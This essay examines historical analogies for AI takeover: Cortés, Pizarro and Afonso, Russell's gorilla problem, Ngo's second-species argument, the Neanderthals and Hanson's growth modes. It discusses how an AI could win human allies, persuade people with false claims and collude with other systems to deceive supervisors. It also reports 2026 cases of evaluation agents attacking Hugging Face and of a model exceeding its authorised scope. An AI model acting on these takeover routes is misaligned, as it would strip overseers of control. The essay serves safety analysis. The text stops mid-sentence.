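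How the Spaniards were able to betray their allies needs its own explanation, and they had help that an AI system might lack. More Spaniards kept arriving from across the ocean, while epidemics reduced their allies' populations. Kokotajlo himself suggested that disease may have made the betrayal possible.

The alliance with Tlaxcala also depended less on diplomatic brilliance than Kokotajlo's summary implies. Tlaxcala was an independent state and an old enemy of the Aztecs, not a city thinking about rebelling, as he describes it. Cortés joined a war that was already under way. That still took judgment, but the opportunity was open to anyone with useful soldiers to offer.

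### How much of it was disease?

The most persistent objection to the analogy is that the conquests succeeded mainly because of smallpox. Matthew Barnett, one of the post's critics, argued that epidemics had wrecked these societies and that technology and strategy were secondary. He pointed to Africa, where Europeans faced societies with technical capabilities similar to or lower than those of the Incas but could not conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and the Europeans needed quinine to survive malaria.

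Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, who had already taken the emperor hostage. It killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and the remaining defenders still fought fiercely. Kokotajlo added that smallpox had nothing to do with Afonso's success, and that where disease did help the conquerors, it did so by causing chaos, which other things can also cause.

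He also argued that the conquests would be startling even after accounting for disease. If a small force with modest advantages took over a region 10,000 times its size, and an epidemic had removed 90% of the region's strength, the force could still have taken over a region 1,000 times its size without the epidemic. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than 10% of its strength. Its chain of command collapses, people do not understand what is killing them, and many survivors are blind or caring for the sick, so it may have almost no capacity to act together. Their main disagreement is over how much strength such a society keeps, which headcounts cannot settle.

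One way to judge how much disease contributed to the conquests is to look at other states that suffered comparable plagues. Kokotajlo predicted, without having checked, that the Black Death did not lead to small bands of outsiders taking over European kingdoms. He seems to be right, but this shows only that a plague is not enough by itself, not that Cortés could have won without one.

The timing in Mexico also supports him less than he thinks. Before smallpox arrived, Cortés had won allies and seized the emperor, but the Spaniards then had to flee Tenochtitlan, and he took it only after the epidemic. In Peru the disease came before the conquest. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac around 1526, along with much of his court and then his chosen heir, and the war between his surviving sons followed. Peru's disunity was therefore partly an effect of the epidemic, so we can't count the two as separate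 advantages. Afonso, who conquered the least of the three, is the only one whose success clearly owed nothing to disease.

For a time Kokotajlo qualified his conclusion with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew this caveat after reading three long history books. One was Charles Mann's *1493*, which gives smallpox a larger role than he does. Another, judging by its title, was William Prescott's account of Mexico and Peru from the 1840s. I would keep the caveat. It weakens the argument only a little, since civil wars and crises are common, and it helps us know what to look for in the AI case.

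### When the conquest was complete

Restall also attacks the "myth of completion", the belief that the Spaniards finished their conquest within a few years. In a passage reproduced on the blog Far Outliers (2012), he writes that Uruguay's first president organised the massacre that finally subdued the Charrúa in the 1830s. He adds that in 1847 the Maya of Yucatán pushed the colonial frontier back to where it had stood in the sixteenth century, and that independent Maya polities survived there into the twentieth.

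Control came slowly even in the heartlands. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of reinforcements, though he could not retake the capital. Kokotajlo dates full Spanish dominance of the region to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. One critic went further and told him that these men did not conquer the Americas, since they toppled two young and unpopular empires with local help and for a long time controlled only a small part of the population.

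Kokotajlo replies that we should look at the "window of opportunity" for resistance, not the date of full control. If the invaders do most of their harm a century after arriving, but nobody has had a realistic chance of expelling them since the second year, then for practical purposes they won in the second year. He asks us to imagine someone in the Americas in 1492 who hears of strangers across the sea. Would there be decades to study them, copy their weapons and unite the quarrelling states, or would events move too fast? He thinks they moved too fast, and he wants to know whether they would with AI too.

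I find this mostly persuasive as a statement of what we should care about. People could lose the ability to reverse course while still holding every office and owning every company. But it makes the historical claim harder to test, because we can tell when that ability was lost only by judging what would have happened if people had acted differently. Manco Inca's rebellion suggests that reversal was still possible in Peru some years after the emperor's capture, and in Yucatán it remained partly possible for three centuries.

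It is also not obvious what anyone should have done while there was still time to act. Eakin (2018), a review in *Book Review* of Restall's later book on Cortés and Montezuma, describes letting the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan as Montezuma's monumental miscalculation. But *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an online essay written partly with AI in mind, says his best move is very hard to name even with hindsight. Killing the strangers might have gained time, or it might have brought a larger army. That uncertainty probably applies to AI better than any of the military details do.

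### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his cases. He replied that three enormous successes from one small region in one short period can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". He said that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have tried and failed.

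But there were a good many failures:

| Place and date | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aden, 1513 | Afonso himself | The defenders beat him off, and he never took the port |
| Coast of China, 1521–22 | Portuguese ships | Ming fleets drove them away; the Portuguese later traded from Macau with permission |
| Maya kingdoms, from 1524 | Pedro de Alvarado, Cortés's lieutenant, and many successors | The highland kingdoms fell within years, but the last lowland kingdom held out until 1697 |
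| Florida, 1528 | Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, with about 300 men | Four survivors eventually reached Mexico |
| South-eastern North America, 1539–43 | Hernando de Soto, a veteran of Pizarro's campaign, with about 600 men | De Soto died, and about half his men got out |
| Southern Chile, from the 1550s | Spanish settlers | The Mapuche killed the governor and stayed independent into the nineteenth century |
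| Most of Africa | The Portuguese and others | Europeans held forts and ports on the coast, and conquered most of the interior only centuries later |

These failures do not contradict the claim that success is "occasionally possible", but they bear on how often such attempts succeed. The table cannot supply that rate, because I chose its rows for their outcomes. A count of every Spanish and Portuguese expedition above a certain size might well support Kokotajlo's case better than the table does. The Spaniards won nearly every time against centralised American empires, since they also annexed the Purépecha state to the west of the Aztecs.

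The failed conquests reveal more about the mechanism. De Soto had horses, steel and first-hand experience of how Pizarro had succeeded, but he still failed, so technology and experience were not enough. He had no empire to capture, with a capital, a ruler whom millions obeyed, and resentful subjects ready to change sides. The Maya and the Mapuche had no single ruler of that kind either, and an invader who defeated one community still had to fight the next. Kokotajlo's explanation therefore seems to need a third factor, a target that is centralised enough to seize and divided enough to supply allies.

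It isn't obvious which of these the modern world resembles. It has nearly two hundred states and no emperor. But if most governments and companies came to rely on a few AI systems for their decisions, whoever controlled those systems might gain some of the power Pizarro gained by holding Atahualpa captive.

### The prediction that led to Afonso

Kokotajlo had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He wanted a third example, predicted from the first two that similar stories would exist from around the same time, and found one. His thesis passed a test of some kind, because it led him to a case he didn't know about. Most people who argue from history don't make and check a prediction like this.

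This was an easy test to pass, though, because he knew that Europeans had built overseas empires in this period, had not said in advance how similar the story had to be, and could keep looking until he found a case that fitted. As an invented example, suppose the chance of finding a third case was 95% if his thesis was right and 70% if the first two successes were mostly luck and disease. The likelihood ratio would be 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, which would raise someone's confidence in the thesis from 50% to 58%.

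Afonso's case also only partly matches those of Cortés and Pizarro. He was carrying out royal policy, had more support from home, and wanted ports rather than empires. Pizarro's success was not independent of Cortés's either, and the more prior experience mattered, the less the two count as separate evidence.

A later prediction of his was more specific and could easily have been wrong. He proposed that Japan withstood Western pressure in the 1850s because it had no experience gap. Its government followed world events through Dutch and Chinese visitors, and the Dutch had warned it before the American fleet under Matthew Perry arrived. He then guessed that Japan's ruler, unlike Montezuma and Atahualpa, would have kept well away from Perry, and found that he had. He added that Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more.

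### Allies, learning and coordination

If the conquests worked roughly as described, a similar conquest by AI would require an AI system to have human allies, learn faster than its opponents, coordinate well enough with other systems, and have an advantage in persuasion. People can investigate these four conditions without further reference to Mexico.

Human allies matter most, because the conquistadors could have done little without them. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, but the advisers end up as the real rulers. The Tlaxcalans' example counters the usual objection that people can switch an AI system off, because they had something close to an off switch and did not use it. When the Spaniards retreated into their territory in the summer of 1520, beaten and far from help, the Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed them. They spared the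 Spaniards because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* lists tribute exemptions, the right to bear arms and somewhat better jobs after colonisation as their rewards.

An off switch therefore helps only if the people who control it are willing to use it. We can check whether a company would withdraw a profitable system on evidence of misalignment while its competitor kept a similar one running, and whether an army would do so during a war. If organisations regularly withdraw valuable systems on such evidence, this part of the analogy fails.

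The conquistadors also gained from claiming to represent a great power that would soon send more men, which in Cortés's case was a lie. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system might similarly tell people, perhaps truthfully, that every later system will give the same advice, so they may as well cooperate with this one.

Both sides in a conquest can learn quickly. Cortés learned enough in two years to rule a country he had known only from rumour. The same essay describes how the Māori acquired firearms through trade, built sophisticated fortifications and held off larger British forces in several battles. They still lost most of their land, but they kept more land and legal recognition than the Aboriginal peoples of Australia, who lived in smaller groups and met the British about fifty years earlier. For AI, the relevant measure is how quickly developers and governments discover and correct new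 kinds of misbehaviour, compared with how quickly new systems introduce them. People have an advantage that Montezuma lacked, since they can test a system before releasing it and read records of what it did.

The history is least helpful on the coordination condition. The conquistadors constantly betrayed one another and still won. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited their divisions, and answers that the conquistadors were presumably "united in the ways that mattered", which comes close to restating the outcome he is trying to explain. He expects AI systems to coordinate well too. Researchers can test this by giving systems from different developers the chance to help one another deceive their human supervisors or to report the attempt. A world with many AI systems is safer than Mexico was if the systems usually report each other, but adding more of them provides little protection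 if they usually collude.

### Persuasion

There is now some good experimental evidence on persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and published them in June 2026 as a preprint, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

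In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A program then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which, and they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. To give the human persuaders a better chance, the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also let the debaters, who included four world champions, choose the topics and paid them for about eight hours of research.

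| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads come from an analysis that pools the three experiments, and the last compares the coached debaters with the AI systems in their own experiment. The coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

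In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. An AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

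This fits Kokotajlo's picture in one respect. He required only an AI somewhat better than its opponents, not one that could talk anyone into anything, and several existing systems meet that description in this setting. But the effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither side had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

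The experiments also differ from what Cortés did. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, they had little at stake, and nobody was arguing the other side. The Tlaxcalans chose a side in a war based on their interests and what they had seen the Spaniards do in battle. Skill at moving a stranger's opinion of a policy by a few points may have little to do with skill at choosing which faction to approach and what to offer it. The researchers mention that a misaligned system might persuade the people auditing it, but they did not test this.

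They also point out that when both sides of a contest have the same AI, the advantage may go to whoever builds it and decides what it will argue for. That would be closer to a human coup than to an AI takeover. In a test closer to the conquest, AI systems and skilled human negotiators would spend several weeks with rival groups that control something valuable and know who is an AI. The result would be who controls the valuable thing at the end.

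## Humans and the other great apes

Cortés and Montezuma belonged to the same species, and neither was obviously more intelligent. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from a much larger difference in intelligence, between humans and gorillas. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and the gorillas' future now depends largely on what humans choose to do. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

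The mountain gorilla is an example of such dependence. Poaching, farming and war brought it close to extinction, though the farmers who cleared its forests mostly wanted fields and had nothing against gorillas. Parks, rangers and vets then helped it recover to a little over 1,000 animals. *Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 forum post, suggests that a capable AI would identify with humans as its precursor, much as people identify somewhat with chimpanzees. But people who feel that kinship have still let wild chimpanzees become endangered, so the comparison is not very reassuring.

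The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans are much more intelligent than gorillas.
2. Humans control the gorillas' future because they are more intelligent.
3. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than humans.
4. So those machines may come to control the humans' future.

The second premise states the linking mechanism, the cause that must also operate in AI. The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that the machines would have goals of their own, as humans did.

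Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes that assumption explicit in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where he sets out what he calls the "second species" argument. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. He defends four claims:

1. People will build AIs that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
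2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, because many kinds of training reinforce the pursuit of goals and some of those goals will grow in scope.
3. By default their goals will conflict with what people want, because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. How likely this is depends on the speed of development, how well people can understand and constrain the systems, and how well they cooperate politically.

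Ngo is most confident in the first claim, then the fourth, the third and the second, in each case assuming that the earlier claims are true. He gives no numbers, but probabilities of 90%, 60%, 70% and 80% for claims one to four would fit his order. Each is above 50%, but together they give all four claims a probability of only about 30%.

None of the four claims mentions apes, so the argument partly holds without the analogy, but the fourth claim still draws support from human history. Ngo writes that the main reason to expect AGI to be a major event is that human history shows how important intelligence is. He adds that humans also needed a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", and worries that his claims about AI goals rely too much on treating AI systems like people.

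The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He considers this far from airtight but likes it as an intuition pump, which is a fair use of the comparison. Using it as more than a heuristic requires knowing why humans ended up in charge.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and ravens

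Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes. On one account, larger brains gave humans better memory, faster learning and longer-range planning, and these abilities gave them control. On another, humans differ mainly in their ability to learn from each other, which allows knowledge to build up over generations.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues compared the two accounts in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved communication, learning from a demonstration, and working out what someone else sees or intends. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better on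 both kinds of task.

| Correct responses (%) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and did about twice as well on the social ones. In one demonstration, described in the Los Angeles Times' *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The toddlers copied her, while the apes tried to bite the tube or break it open.

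The physical result is less clear-cut than it looks from the averages. The children did better than both ape species on three of the four causality tasks, and Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Participants could also guess the answer on many more of the physical tasks than the social ones, which would tend to narrow the differences between the species' scores.

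The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected to the social result in a letter, *Comparing social skills of children and apes*, because the experimenters were human and so only the children were dealing with their own species. Apes tested with a familiar ape, or with a human they had bonded with, have learned from demonstrations and passed skills on faithfully. Herrmann and colleagues had already answered that earlier studies using these social tasks found no significant effect of the experimenter's species, and Tomasello and Call (2008), both members of Herrmann's team, later defended such comparisons more generally. Later research has probably narrowed the apparent gap in social skills. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a 2020 review, describes chimpanzees looking towards the place where another individual wrongly believes an object to be, which suggests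 some grasp of false beliefs.

The study does not directly explain human control of the planet, because it tested two-year-olds rather than adults. It does suggest that much of the difference between adult humans and chimpanzees arises after age two, as children absorb what others know. The test scores are also a poor guide to power. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports that eight hand-raised ravens, given an adapted version of the tasks, scored much like adult apes on most of the scales. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports largely similar results for 18 macaques and baboons.

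### Henrich's case for culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance to cumulative culture, the body of tools, techniques and customs that grows over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern that is toxic unless prepared properly. The explorers, who were presumably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, followed only part of the preparation method and starved while eating large amounts of the fern.

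In a 2004 article on Tasmania, Henrich described how the size of a population could affect its skills. Suppose *N* people each try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, but results vary with a spread β, so a few people surpass the person they copied. With the distribution Henrich chose, the best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the mean, and the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the best. Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

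β ln *N* + 0.577β − α.

Skill grows if the population is above a threshold and declines if it is below it. The threshold is about 620 people if α is seven times β, and about 1,670 if α is eight times β. Henrich used this to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost bone tools and some other technologies after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Vaesen and colleagues disputed this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), arguing that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence for a link between population and technology is weak.

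The two accounts of human success also overlap. A chimpanzee raised in a human family does not learn algebra, so people need an unusual brain to make use of culture. Culture may in turn favour better brains. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that zoo orangutans from the more sociable Sumatran species solved problems better than those from the more solitary Bornean one. We would expect this if opportunities for social learning also select for individual intelligence. Henrich is probably right that a clever human alone would have little power over gorillas, but this doesn't make individual intelligence unimportant.

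### One system or many

If individual intelligence gave humans control, the main danger comes from the single most capable AI system, and regulators should watch how capable that system is. The number of copies would matter less.

If culture gave humans control, a single AI system is less worrying than the gorilla comparison suggests, because it would face a whole civilisation. However, it would start with some of that civilisation's knowledge, because developers train AI on a large share of what people have written. It would mainly lack the knowledge that nobody wrote down, which was the kind Burke and Wills needed. The greater danger would come from many systems that pass on what they learn.

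Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of what this would involve, although he designed it for people. Copying a trained model is almost exact, so α is close to zero. But identical copies with identical experience have nothing to learn from each other, so β is also close to zero. A million such copies could do a lot of work, but they would not have a culture. They would begin to develop something like a culture if they did different work, kept what they learned and passed on the best of it. If α were zero, a million systems would gain only about 2.8 times as much per generation as a hundred would, because the gain grows with the logarithm of *N*. The length of a generation could matter more, since a human generation takes about 25 years and AI systems could share their results within hours.

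In an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo agrees that people underrate cultural evolution. He imagines speeding up 10,000 of the best scientists and their computers by a factor of 1,000, which would give them 500 years of thinking in six months, although they would find it harder to deal with the outside world. But he thinks safety researchers should start with a single system, because if the first system is aligned, its copies will be too, and having many copies of a misaligned system provides little protection.

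Ngo's reasoning works for exact copies, but is less convincing for systems that keep learning from one another. Human culture has changed what people want without much change in their genes. For example, people in rich countries now choose to have far fewer children than their great-grandparents did. AI systems that start out aligned might similarly drift as they adopt each other's habits and conclusions, so developers would have to test the group's behaviour as well as the original system's.

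On the cultural account, people also have a means of control that gorillas never had. Developers can decide whether an AI system keeps notes, reads what other systems write or has its output used in later training. Researchers could test how much these channels matter by letting successive groups of AI agents inherit their predecessors' notes, with no further training, and comparing them with groups that start afresh. If the groups with notes keep improving over many rounds, the cultural mechanism operates in AI. If they soon level off, the analogy gives more reason to watch individual systems.

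### The Neanderthals

Humans' lead over gorillas is so large that AI might never have a comparable lead over us. The disappearance of the Neanderthals seems to show that a smaller lead is enough for one group to replace another. Their brains were about as large as ours, and they lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. In *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (2014), Higham and colleagues redated sites across Europe and found that the Neanderthals were gone by about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with *Homo sapiens* for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

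One explanation is that modern humans outcompeted the Neanderthals. In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) showed mathematically that a small population with a sufficiently advanced culture can displace a larger one. Axel Timmermann (2020) simulated competition, interbreeding and abrupt climate change together in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*. His model produced a realistic extinction only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting food, while climate and interbreeding had smaller effects. Neanderthals had also already survived many cold periods, which counts against the climate explanation.

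Other models explain the Neanderthals' extinction without assuming that *Homo sapiens* was superior. Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 individuals in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*. Inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and chance could together wipe out populations of every size they tested within 10,000 years. Kolodny and Feldman (2017) assumed that the two species had equal abilities in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift*. *Homo sapiens* still replaced the Neanderthals in their model, because migrants kept arriving from Africa while no Neanderthals came from elsewhere. Some Neanderthals were also absorbed into the larger *Homo sapiens* population, and people whose ancestry lies outside Africa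 still get about 2% of their DNA from them.

These models can show that a cause would have been sufficient under certain birth rates, migration rates and population sizes, but not yet that it was responsible, because several causes reproduce the same outcome and nobody knows the true rates well enough to choose between them. Timmermann's simulations count against climate as the sole cause, but he had to adjust the strength of competition to match the dates. Better dating would help separate the causes. For example, if it showed that Neanderthals were already declining in regions the newcomers had not yet reached, competition would look less important.

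The Neanderthals therefore provide little support for the premise that intelligence gives control. *Homo sapiens* also lived in the Levant about 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals were living there tens of thousands of years later, so *Homo sapiens* did not always replace Neanderthals when the two met. Kolodny and Feldman's model is perhaps the most interesting for AI, because it suggests that a steady supply of newcomers can matter more than their ability, and companies can copy an AI system much faster than people can raise children.

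### Designers and owners

The most important difference between the two cases is that developers choose what an AI system trains on, test it before release and own or rent the computers it needs. Gorillas did not design humans, choose their motives or own the land they lived on. Matthew Barnett, who also criticised the conquest analogy, objects to comparing AI with other beings at all.

Russell accepts much of this. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (fourth edition, 2020), he and Peter Norvig write that we would be wise to be cautious about a superhuman AI that arrived from outer space in a black box. But people design AI systems, so if the systems took control, it would be because the design had failed. This changes the question from whether humans would lose a contest to whether engineers can design the systems safely. It does not show that they can, and Ngo's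 third claim is that the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Engineers would have to give a system goals that hold up in situations its training did not cover, including those where it could resist correction.

AI systems also did not evolve to compete. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, a study of how people think and learn in a resource-sharing game, describes two main explanations for the rapid growth of the human brain. The first is that people became intelligent by outwitting each other, and the second is that they did so by learning from each other. If the first is right, intelligence and rivalry developed together in humans, but we have no strong reason to expect them to occur together in a machine.

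This objection bears on Ngo's second claim, the one in which he has least confidence. He answers that training can produce goals without any evolutionary struggle, because it rewards systems that pursue them. Companies also select among systems by keeping the ones customers like. Dogs may be a closer comparison here than early humans. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs, which people have in some sense selected to live in human cultures, do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. This kind of selection made dogs good at reading people without making them dangerous rivals, but the breeders were always much more capable than the dogs.

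In 2026, developers could still hold back systems that outscored human experts on many tests. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

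So higher test scores do not always bring control, as the case of ravens shows. Doing better than a mathematician on a mathematics test does not give a system power over the people who run its computers. The simplest version of the gorilla argument, that whoever scores higher takes charge, is therefore false.

But the pauses do not show how stronger systems would behave. The paused systems may have lacked the ability to resist, or any tendency to try, and a later system might have both. People also have to notice a problem before they can respond to it, and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The history of the apes is another reason for caution. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time it posed little threat to gorillas. An observer 50,000 years ago could have wrongly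 concluded that large brains do not lead to control of other species.

It is also easier to withhold an unreleased model than to withdraw one that people rely on. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) is closer to this concern, but uses the gorilla image differently. Its gorilla is the proverbial 800-pound one that nobody can ignore, and it stands for AI, whereas Russell's gorillas stand for humans. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some AI systems already function as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. A system qualifies if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. They do not claim that such systems are conscious or more intelligent than people. The systems' power comes partly from organisations that redesign their procedures around a system until removing it would be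 very disruptive.

Their criterion is rather broad. One of their examples is a fraud-detection system whose warnings lead a bank to freeze a customer's account. The customer cannot bypass the system, but the bank can change its settings or switch it off, so the bank still seems to hold most of the power. The example would be more troubling if the bank could no longer process payments without the system. One could measure this kind of dependence by asking organisations to run important services for a week without their AI systems and recording how many succeed.

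## The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions as a growth series

Writers who compare AI with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions are mostly arguing about speed, while those who compare it with conquerors or early humans are mostly arguing about control. The world economy grew extremely slowly while people lived by hunting and gathering, faster once they farmed, and much faster once they industrialised. If AI begins another period of faster growth, the earlier jumps might show how fast the economy will grow.

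### Hanson's three modes of growth

The economist Robin Hanson quantified this idea in a working paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He needed estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over two million years. No such records exist, so he used a series that the economic historian Brad De Long had built from population estimates. Using population is reasonable for most of history, because when people lived near subsistence, extra output mainly led to population growth. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer estimates, which put the population at about 10,000 in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The full series had 54 data points.

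Hanson modelled the growth series as three modes. Within a mode, output grows exponentially, so it always takes the same time to double. An extra parameter for each transition lets the new mode take over suddenly or gradually. The average error of the fitted curve was 1.7%.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
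| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the same two ratios, its doubling time is

6.3 years / 144 = 0.044 years, or about 16 days, or

6.3 years / 246 = 0.026 years, or about 9 days.

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". He sketched a case in which the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

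But three modes yield only two ratios, so the closeness of the two answers means very little. If each ratio is an independent draw from the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula for predicting a new draw from two earlier ones gives a 95% range for the next doubling time of about 49 minutes to 12 years. The top of that range is slower than Hanson's industrial mode. He found a third ratio by adding the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared. Hunting grew 152 times faster than that, which is consistent with the other two ratios, but it compares economic output with brain size, which is a different quantity.

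The predicted doubling time also depends on which curve one fits. A sum of four exponentials fit almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, and gave next doubling times between 0.05 and 4 years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message Hanson sent to a mailing list in June 1998, gave a range from one month to four years. By the December 2000 version of the paper, he expected a doubling time "measured in days", though he said the history suggests this only weakly.

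Hanson had less success with dates. If each mode lasts until output has doubled about as many times as it did in the earlier modes, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting the doublings gives 2067 or 2075. He also checked the method by fitting the three-mode model only to data from before 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output actually grew 37-fold. The prediction was too low mainly because the model placed the shift to industry about forty years too late. He concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates.

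Growth since then has not matched the series' rates either. No one has observed the world economy double in 6.3 years. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, and he treated this as a stage in a slow transition in which industry would overtake the older mode in 2020. His parameters imply growth of roughly 5.5% a year by that date. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a post for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. The economy had therefore not moved towards the rate from which Hanson extrapolated.

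### Growth that speeds up continuously

Hanson's modes replace one another in jumps, but the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) describes growth as a continuous process. More people have more ideas, and everyone can benefit from each idea. Better techniques then produce more food, which supports more people. In Kremer's simplest model, each person is equally likely to have an idea, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. As long as people live near subsistence, population keeps pace with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to population.

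Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by mainland Australia and then Tasmania, while the people of small Flinders Island had died out. This order fits his model, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

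Roodman uses a more general equation, in which *y* is the level of output, *g* its growth rate, and *s* and *B* are constants:

*g* = *s* × *y*^*B*

If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's model. For any *B* above zero, output reaches infinity in finite time, which economists call hyperbolic growth. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B*, so each doubling takes less time than the last. With *B* = 1 and a first doubling of 20 years, the next doublings take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 40 years. Roodman estimates that *B* is about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. Each doubling then takes 68% as long as the previous one, and a series that begins with 20 years adds up to 63 years.

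Calculus gives the same result. Since *dy*/*dt* = *s* × *y*^(1+*B*), output at time *t* is

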